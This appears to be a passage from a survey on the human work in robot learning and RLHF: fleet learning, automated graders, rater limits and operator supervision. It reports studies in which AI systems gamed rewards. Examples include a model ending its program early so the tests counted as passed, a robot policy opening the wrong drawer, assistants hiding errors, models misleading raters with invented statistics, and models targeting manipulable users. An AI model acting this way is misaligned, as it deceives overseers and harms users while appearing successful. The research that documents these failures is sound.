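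For example, a robot may let the lid topple while closing a phone box. The system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the failed attempt and searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second of recording on either side of each, and trains the policy to imitate those movements more often. It never trains the policy to imitate the failed attempt.

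The system does this by giving each one-second segment $i$ of a successful recording a priority $w_i$, and it draws training examples in proportion to these priorities. After each failure that yields a match, it updates them:

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of the segment that lies inside a match, from 0 to 1. New segments start at 0.5. After one failure, a fully matching segment rises to 1.44 and a segment without a match falls to 0.44, so training draws the matching one about three times as often. The factor 0.88 makes old failures count for less, but if a failure keeps recurring, training continues to frequently draw the segments that remedy it.

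Strictly speaking, this is supervised learning on the robots' own successes and not reinforcement learning. The system has no critic, and the success label only determines which attempts the policy copies. Copying its own successes can still improve a policy, as Yu and colleagues show. Let $J(\theta)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ succeeds. Then

$$\nabla J(\theta)=J(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;\Big|\;\text{success}\Big]$$

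where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. The left side is the change in the parameters that raises the success rate fastest. The expectation on the right is the change that makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, which is what imitation aims for. The two therefore point in the same direction. The argument covers only a small change and successes by the current policy, whereas the store also contains older ones.

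Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times per task, 60 times on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. This checks whether a policy works on machines it has not trained on, though all the robots were the same model.

| Task | Training robots | Demonstrations only | After human corrections | After fleet learning | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
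| Folding clothes | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The final policies outperformed the average human operator on every task, which is strong evidence that robots can make the last and most tedious improvements without further corrections. But most of the gain came from earlier human corrections, which raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%. Fleet learning then raised it to 97.3%. For phone packaging, the corrections came from 978 successful attempts in which operators controlled the robot for 58.4% of the recorded frames.

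The method also needs a large fleet. Success on phone packaging started at 79.2%. Training lowered it to 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight, but raised it to 86.7% with 16. Yu and colleagues suspect that small fleets record too few kinds of success to match with their failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment does not separate the effect of fleet size from that of data quantity. When the researchers removed the step that looks up similar moments and sampled all successes equally, training with 16 robots lowered success to 64.2%.

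Yu and colleagues also compared their method with their own versions of Recap and the RL token, which scored 75.0% and 85.0% on phone packaging. Recap had 458 new attempts to learn from and the RL token had about 40, while the 96-robot run produced 9,834. Recap also had only one round of training. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method learns more from the same data.

The labels and resets required a lot of human work. The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, and operators had to label an attempt somewhere in the fleet every 2.5 seconds on average. When the operators took an hour for lunch, all 96 robots stopped.

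### Models and programs that grade language models

Developers of language models have replaced part of the raters' work in two ways. One is to have another model judge the answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed an influential version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", about what makes an answer harmful. In the first stage, a language model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to a principle. These comparisons replaced human judgements of harmlessness in the data for the reward model, and the rest of the training was standard RLHF.

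People still wrote the principles, chose what kinds of prompts to include, and supplied about 135,000 comparisons of how helpful answers were. The model supplied about 183,000 comparisons of harmlessness. Using the model's feedback also led to errors. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added the same stock phrases to most of its answers to provocative prompts, because the reward model scored such answers highly.

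Feedback from models has since become a routine part of training, mainly because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while model comparisons are consistent but biased. Because the bias is consistent, a developer cannot remove it by buying more comparisons from the same model.

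The other approach is to have a program check the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known solution, and for code it runs a set of tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason using only rewards from such checks, without first having it imitate worked examples. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for this training because the policy might have learned to exploit it.

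A proof checker such as Lean is stricter than a comparison of final answers because it accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the previous ones. Google DeepMind used Lean's checks as the reward for AlphaProof, a system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into Lean's language. Lean cannot detect an error in that translation because it checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement.

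By 2026, tests and proof checkers were standard sources of reward for code and mathematics. People still have to choose the problems and write the tests or formal statements, though models increasingly help with both. Tests are easier to cheat than proof checkers because they cover only some of what a program should do. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to end its program before all the tests had run, which the training software counted as a pass.

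### Robots that practise without labels or resets

Robotics researchers now use the same substitutes for the work that Collective Experience Learning leaves to people. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that robots can collect data at scale on their own only if labels and resets are reliable. Both are simple for grasping objects but not for washing a cup. In QT-Opt, an earlier grasping project, seven robot arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours.

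Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoid most resets by choosing each task to suit the current scene. If the last attempt left a drawer open, for example, the robot can practise closing it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, identifies the possible tasks, and the system favours those the robot has recently failed at. The model then compares images from before and after each attempt to judge whether it succeeded.

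Over five runs, average success on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts without needing human labels, but people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, mostly because it had dropped something in an awkward position. They had also recorded 50 demonstrations for each task and chosen four pairs of tasks that undo each other.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) moves the human work to the beginning. People record a few minutes of successes and failures, which AI coding agents use to write a success check and a reset routine. After people assess the results, the agents improve the policy by themselves. The paper reports 99% success on tasks such as cutting a zip tie, but an attempt counts as a success even if the robot needs several of its eight permitted retries. Eight independent tries with a 50% chance each would give 99.6%,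 though these retries are not independent.

A rule for when to call a person can also make a robot ask for help it doesn't need. In *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026), a cheap arm moved a cube into a tray and back, so that each task reset the other. In some sessions, the robot asked for help after two failures in a row. Those sessions needed twice as many interventions per success as sessions without the rule, and saved no robot time. An attempt right after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other, so there was little reason to stop. The trial lasted only 51 minutes, and most of the extra human time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

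### When the automatic judge is wrong

A wrong verdict does more damage than an unnecessary call for help, because the policy learns from the verdict. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it was meant to lie on, and two out of five to another in which the robot had opened the drawer as instructed.

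Policies can learn to exploit such mistakes during training. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when general-purpose models supplied the only reward, policies mainly failed by learning to look successful without completing the task. Fang and colleagues saw no sign of this. Their judge was right on all 100 pairs of test images, and at the end of training it estimated a success rate of 70.4%, close to the human figure of 71.9%. Their method also kept the policy close to a pretrained model and allowed only small corrections, which may have made it harder for the policy to cheat.

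A policy can get better at a task while also learning to exploit errors in its reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are not the HIL-SERL team, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores images of an attempt. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed by opening the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied correct rewards instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, up from 8.3% before training.

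The cause lies in what the wrong drawer competes with. Most early failures accomplish almost nothing and score very low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. With the penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting policy, the best achievable policy changes the share of each outcome roughly as follows:

$$p_k'=\frac{p_k\,e^{s_k/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{s_j/\beta}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of outcome $k$ before training, $p_k'$ is its share afterwards, $s_k$ is its score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the policy starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, and the judge scores these at 0.8, 0.75 and 0.1. With $\beta=0.5$, successes rise to 36% and wrong drawers to 27%. Wrong drawers become more common even though the judge correctly scores the right drawer higher, because both outcomes score far above the other failures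 and replace them.

The usual checks miss this problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers largely removed the effect by scoring images in which they had digitally returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place. With this correction, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9. Without the correction, a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise and had no reason to check for wrong-drawer failures.

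## The case that human judgement is itself the limit

Even a perfect success check only tests for what somebody decided to count as success. Researchers who see human judgement as the limit argue that the problem begins with that decision, so neither more data nor fewer operators will fix it. If raters reward the wrong behaviour, collecting more ratings only gives a more precise measure of a mistaken goal.

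In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide these problems into tractable ones, which a better version of RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which need a different method to solve fully. Careless mistakes are tractable, because developers can reduce them even if some always remain. The fundamental problems include these three: people judge difficult work badly, a system can mislead them, and one reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree. For the first, Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They describe the boundary between the classes as soft, and some of the arguments below depend on which class a problem belongs to.

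### Raters who see only part of what happened

Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using raters' judgements of flat images. The hand moved into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, and a second camera would probably have shown the raters where the hand was.

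Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from raters with a restricted view. Let $s$ be everything that happens in an attempt, $G(s)$ its true total reward, and $o(s)$ the part that the rater sees. The rater has to guess the rest. If $B(s'\mid o)$ is the probability that the rater assigns to the course of events $s'$ after seeing $o$, then the attempt appears to be worth

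$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ and not $G$.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, half of the attempts fail, and a user who sees no error is 80% sure that the installation worked. The user then values an assistant that shows its errors at 0.4 on average, and one that hides them at 0.8. Both are actually worth 0.5, but training favours the one that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

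An assistant can also try too hard to make a good impression, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 to the user, but reading a long log that confirms it worked reduces that value to 0.9. If the user would rate the installation at only 0.8 without the log, the assistant would produce the log, although the user would be better off without it. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and the policy that RLHF favours is not truly the best one, that policy has at least one of these two faults.

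Developers could correct for the restricted view if they knew how raters form their beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this correction sometimes recovers the true reward, but in other cases very different rewards fit the same comparisons. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives conditions under which the ambiguity disappears. But it also states that nobody can realistically model people's beliefs precisely, since nobody even has a list of the features people pay attention to.

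These theorems are about idealised raters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested 45 real ones in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program, and did not know whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. They approved more of the model's outputs after RLHF, but the share that were correct barely changed.

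| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a text, reward model made for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions on a text, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

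The question-answering half of this evidence has since weakened. In their ICLR Blogposts post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original training code and found that it cut the texts so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the texts at all. Neither the policy nor the reward model could identify the right answer, so the policy could learn little except to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

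They did not repeat the study with human raters. They found a milder version of the fault in the programming task, where training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment measures how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. The original result is still good evidence of what happens when the judge cannot check the answer. It also suggests that better-informed judges may prevent much of the damage.

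One way to inform raters is to show them the outcome of the advice they are rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew the products' features, while customers had to ask about them. When simulated customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but their benefit fell below zero, making them worse off than if they had bought nothing. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did. Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate the purchase and its outcome before the customer gave a rating. Satisfaction and benefit rose together, because the simulated outcome did not depend on the assistant's claims and overselling no longer raised ratings. An online study with human participants had results consistent with this.

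*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern under ordinary RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to over 80%, while the model's answers in a shopping task contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements. Judging answers by their outcomes would catch some of this, but only where the outcomes arrive soon or a model can simulate them well.

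Other models can also help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program, splitting a task into smaller parts or debating each other. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such help on errors that mislead people. They also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

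### What a comparison leaves out

Even a rater who sees everything conveys very little information with each comparison, and other raters may want something else. Casper and colleagues report that in three large RLHF projects, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers in only 63 to 77% of cases.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.1 on a scale of benefit for 55% of people, and worse by 1 for the other 45%. On average, A is worse by about 0.4. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 55% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx 0.2$. More comparisons make this estimate more precise, but they don't show how much A harms the 45%.

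*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces the problem to *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

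Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that if developers sample the pairs evenly, the reward model instead ranks answers by their average share of wins against all the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

This makes the ranking depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose developers add an answer C, which the 55% rank last and the 45% rank between B and A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. The reward model now ranks B above A, although everyone's preference between A and B is unchanged.

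Some disagreement is harmless. If the hidden influences are random noise that is independent and equally large for every answer, the system ranks answers in order of their average benefit, so ordinary carelessness tends to average out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving extreme preferences less weight can help, since a system that caters to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

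Randomness in people's choices can even show how strongly they prefer an answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that a person gets benefits $u_1$ and $u_2$, each between 0 and 1, from answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u_1-u_2)\big)$, where $k$ measures how consistently people choose what benefits them. With $k=5$, the mildly interested 55% in the example above pick A only 62% of the time, while the 45% whom it harms almost never do. A then wins about 35% of comparisons and correctly loses to B.

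Gölz and colleagues measure the remaining loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the benefit that a method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison, then in the worst case this ratio is at least

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

for any method. For $k=5$ this is about 2.5, so some populations would get only about 40% of the benefit they could have had. As $k$ approaches 0, the bound approaches 1, because people who choose less consistently reveal more about how much they care. When $k$ is large, RLHF can do about twice as badly as the bound, and its loss can grow exponentially with $k$ once the penalty for leaving the starting policy comes into play. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in direct comparisons, essentially matches the bound. Part of the loss therefore comes from RLHF and part from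 the comparisons themselves.

It is doubtful that real choices reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer either corrected answer to its uncorrected version, so both corrections win almost every comparison and the Bradley-Terry formula treats them as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model, even for a single person, because they don't show which improvements matter more.

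Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, and the raters reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. Models trained on these amounts scored higher on preference benchmarks than models trained on comparisons. But the amounts are hypothetical, because the raters paid nothing. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by how much those amounts vary. This removes most evidence that one rater has more at stake than another, and the Pell Grant example depends on that evidence.

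Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that keeps disagreement visible by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. When the new model scored each answer by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method still learns from comparisons, so the impossibility result still applies. Someone must also decide how much weight to give the low end, which means judging whose objections count.

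### Wishes that change, and that a system can change

RLHF also assumes that people's wishes stay the same while the system serves them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if they had already persuaded him. The first such recommendation scores −100 by his original wishes, and each later one scores +100 by his new wishes. Over three steps, the total is $-100+100+100=100$, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as they arrive does best by changing what he wants.

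Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose wishes should count, and each has a serious flaw. If Bob's first wishes always count, the system will keep following them after he has legitimately changed his mind. A rule that counts his final wishes leaves the system free to influence him in any way that leaves him satisfied. According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF for language models resembles this second rule because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Looking only one step ahead does not help either, since clickbait succeeds immediately and loses the user's trust later. The most cautious rule allows only actions that every possible version of Bob would prefer to inaction, which may often leave the system unable to do anything.

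This also limits the remedy proposed by Liang and colleagues. Rating an assistant in hindsight removes the reward for false claims about a television, but an assistant that persuades its user to want less would still get good ratings. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

Examples like Bob's show that the incentive exists, but not how often systems act on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so inspecting typical conversations would probably have revealed nothing wrong.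 Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the experiment with paid raters, accept that training on users' own feedback has already produced such behaviour in commercial systems.

Asking people for a preference may also influence it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then give their reasons. Four times per person, the page asking for reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

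The experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong, because the answers were swapped only after participants had chosen. Real rating platforms do not swap answers, and paid participants may care little about which of two unfamiliar answers they pick. But if raters' preferences are this weak, fitting a reward model to a single choice per pair greatly overstates their strength.

### People in every phase

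Replacing operators and raters removes people from only part of the process. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff and colleagues divide a project into four phases. During development, specialists define the task, the states and actions, and the reward. During learning, people demonstrate, advise and give feedback. During evaluation, experts in the field decide whether the policy is ready, needs more training or was given the wrong task. During deployment, customers and users decide where to use the policy, and developers decide whether it should keep learning. The project can return to an earlier phase at any point.

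AutoSERL's fixed rules automate only one of these activities, the operator's interventions during learning. Retzlaff and colleagues use a forestry robot as their running example. If its developers reward it only for arriving quickly, the robot may drive over seedlings, and better automatic corrections would just help it arrive sooner.

Developers also choose who gives feedback. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the researchers' views influenced the data before anyone rated an answer. A later check may miss the resulting bias because developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. Training and evaluation then both depend on human approval, and Casper and colleagues warn that they will tend to fail together. Training can also amplify a shared bias, as a later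 section explains.

Models that replace raters also have weaknesses. Wu asked fifteen language models to compare answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this false statement, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the models' earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation. When explicitly pressured to change a correctly reported choice, the typical model did so about 91% of the time. These figures probably overstate the risk in automated pipelines, where judges rarely face an insistent user, but they show how much a model's verdict can depend on how someone asks for it.

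Retzlaff and colleagues identify the phases where humans influence reinforcement learning, but they do not measure how much bias enters in each. Their article is mainly about making learned policies understandable, and it refers readers to other work on bias and fairness. Some human influence is necessary, since somebody has to decide what a robot or a chatbot is for. It is riskiest where no instrument can check the result, because a biased rater can then distort both the training and the evaluation.

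Casper and colleagues therefore recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail for different reasons. They add that these may be hard to find because many of the problems they describe also affect other methods.

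## Does human effort fall as tasks and robots multiply?

Even if people have to stay involved, their share of the work might become negligible. That depends on whether a company puts more robots on the same task, gives its robots longer tasks, or gives them a greater variety of tasks. Most evidence of falling effort comes from a policy practising a single task until it rarely needs help. This is weak evidence about the effort needed for the next task, because people have to record new demonstrations, build a new success check and learn how to correct the robot on that task.

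### How many robots one person can serve

If a robot needs a person's hands for a share $u$ of the time, one person can serve at most $1/u$ robots: two at 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%.

In practice the number is lower, because robots don't take turns. If $N$ robots need help at random and independently of one another, the probability that two or more need it at once is

$$P(\text{two or more})=1-(1-u)^N-Nu(1-u)^{N-1}$$

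With 12 robots and $u=0.05$, no robot needs help 54% of the time, exactly one does 34% of the time, and two or more do 12% of the time. The work fills only 60% of the operator's day, but calls for help still regularly overlap.

Waiting makes this worse because a robot in the queue still needs help when the next one calls for it. In a standard queueing model, where the time between calls and the time needed to handle each one vary randomly, an average of about 0.5 out of 12 robots are waiting. With 20 robots, the theoretical maximum for one person, the average is about 2.7. The delay only wastes time if an arm is jammed against a socket, but an arm about to spill a beaker needs help immediately.

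The share $u$ also has to include all the work that needs a person, but published intervention rates usually leave out resets. Suppose an operator corrects a robot 1% of the time and also spends five seconds resetting the scene after every 45-second attempt. The resets take up 10% of the cycle, so $u$ is 11% and the limit falls from 100 robots to nine. The operator also has to spend time watching for problems unless software does it.

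### Two people for twelve robots

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. The floor operator walks among the robots, resets the scenes, and presses a key on a portable keyboard to alert the teleoperator when a robot is about to fail. The teleoperator then takes control of that robot from a virtual-reality station. A model trained on the floor operator's past decisions can also alert the teleoperator. When resetting a scene, the floor operator recreates situations in which the policy often fails, so that the corrections address its weaknesses.

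The robots did laboratory work, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator and moving test tubes between racks. Each started from a policy trained on demonstrations and went through one or two rounds of practice, corrections and retraining.

| Task | Demonstrations | Human recoveries used, round 1 | Human recoveries used, round 2 | Success at the start → after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker into refrigerator | 94 | 201 | 242 | 20% → 45% → 80% |
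| Plate into reader | 112 | 168 | 134 | 30% → 45% → 90% |
| Four test tubes | 150 | 352 | 300 | 35% → 55% → 95% |
| Stir bar and beaker | 101 | 230 | none | 55% → 90% |

On the three tasks with two rounds, the researchers used 721 human recoveries in the first round and 676 in the second, a drop of only 6% even though the policies had improved considerably by then. The researchers decided how much to collect, so a smaller second round might have been enough. Still, the results don't show that the better policies needed much less human data to improve further.

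The system did get more out of each human recovery. A model called VLAC-CUT divides the robots' own recordings into stretches that make progress, recover from a mistake, achieve nothing or cause a failure, and training uses only the first two kinds. With the same number of human recoveries, policies that also learned from these recordings gained on average 2.2 times as many percentage points of success as policies trained without them. Both sets of policies came from the same twelve-robot arrangement, so this comparison doesn't measure the labour saved by splitting the work between two operators.

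Skilled operators also remain scarce. Zhai and colleagues write that a teleoperator often needs weeks or months of training. To insert a test tube, for example, the operator has to consistently slow down near the hole and hold the tube high enough to clear it, because the policy learns from these habits. At six robots per person, a fleet of 1,200 in training would need 200 people on every shift, half of them trained to this standard.

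### Robots that call for help

An operator can serve more robots if software monitors them for failures. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a failure detector compares the attempt so far with recorded demonstrations, using the policy's internal representation of the camera images. If even the closest demonstration is too different, the robot joins a queue and the next idle operator takes over. If necessary, the arm first moves back to an earlier point in the attempt while a person puts the objects back.

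The researchers compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier system that requires a person to watch the robot all the time. Both learn by imitation, not reinforcement, but they face the same supervision problem. Over three rounds of testing with retraining in between, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA's rate had further to fall, since it started higher, partly because moving the arm back created extra work in the first round.

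Only the towel-folding task ran on several robots at once. With three robots instead of one, the operators recorded more than twice as much corrective data in the same 20 minutes. This made better use of their time, but they also spent more of it steering robots.

The detector's mistakes limit how many robots an operator can serve. Its accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks in the main comparison. In a further test on hanging up a mug, it caught 78% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successful attempts. False alarms add to $u$, and missed failures leave robots working on attempts that will not succeed. The detector also cannot monitor a new task without demonstrations of that task.

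### Faster training does not mean less labour

A fleet can also pool its experience. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which robots made by AgiBot send their recordings to a central computer, which trains one policy and sends updates back to every robot. The researchers measured how long fleets of different sizes took to reach 80% success at restocking groceries.

| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Total robot-minutes | Success after three hours |
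|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 | 92.5% |

Four robots reached the same performance 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65% more robot time in total. If each robot needs a person for the same share of its time, human work also rises by 65%. A larger fleet therefore trains a policy sooner, and to a higher standard within three hours, but does not reduce the human labour.

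The saving in human effort comes after training, when any number of robots of the same kind can use the finished policy. If training takes 100 hours of human work, that is ten hours per robot for a fleet of ten and six minutes per robot for a fleet of 1,000. This is the strongest reason to expect effort per robot to fall, and it applies as long as the robots do the same task in similar conditions.

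Corrections were also a much better use of people's time than further demonstrations. For a policy pretrained on half the available data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Several robots may have practised at once during those three hours, but the difference is large.

In a larger test, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy on 16 robots and eight tasks, including restocking shelves, making tea and packing shoes. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, its average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Operators stepped in when they thought it necessary, and the 60 hours do not include their time.

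This average combines success rates on the shop tasks with a more lenient score that gives credit for each completed step on the four longer tasks. The policy scored 0.89 on making tea. If that task had six steps and each succeeded 89% of the time independently, the whole task would succeed about half the time.

Fleets can also improve without further expert corrections, as up to 96 robots did in *Learning from Fleet Experience*.

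### Why longer tasks are harder to learn

A long task succeeds only if each of its parts does. If part $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ once the robot has reached it, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

If a robot has a 90% chance of completing each part of a task, independently of the other parts, its chance of completing the whole task is about 35% with ten parts and about 12% with twenty. A robot that does each part fairly well can therefore go many attempts without any reward.

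The reward it does get carries little information. If the robot improves one of ten parts from 90% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 34.9% to 36.8%, and telling this improvement from chance would take thousands of attempts. After a failure, the reward is zero whichever part went wrong, so a better grasp gets no reward if the robot drops the object a minute later. When an early part fails, the robot also gets no practice at the later ones.

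A critic can in principle work out which early movements matter, but it learns this slowly because each update passes information about success back from one step to the step before. In Wang and colleagues' work, the longer tasks last three to five minutes, or thousands of steps. To speed up learning, they made each update span ten blocks of movements when training on stored recordings.

During live practice, they went back to updates that spanned a single block because longer ones worked less well. They suspect the operators' interventions were partly responsible. If the policy starts a stretch of movements and a person finishes it, the success partly reflects the person's skill. The critic may then overrate what the policy did, which can make a long attempt harder to learn from.

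Corrections without any reward helped even less on some long tasks. When Wang and colleagues used HG-DAgger, which copies successful behaviour, the score on the tea task fell from 0.64 to 0.60, although the score for packing shoes rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Their reinforcement learning method reached 0.89 on the tea task and 0.92 on packing shoes.

The difficulty appears even in tasks that last a few seconds. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in 98%, 36% and 16% of attempts respectively, while policies trained with the researchers' own method succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68%. HIL-SERL's results on the ball and the sandbag are far below the perfect scores in its developers' own tests.

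Their method treats each intervention as a preference for the operator's action over the one the policy proposed. How strongly the policy follows this preference in state $s$ depends on a learned weight, which training moves towards

$$\beta(s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

where $Q$ is the critic and $\sigma$ is the function that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. The weight is close to 1 where the critic rates the operator's action much higher, and falls below one half once the policy's own action looks better. The policy can therefore stop following a person whose advice it has outgrown.

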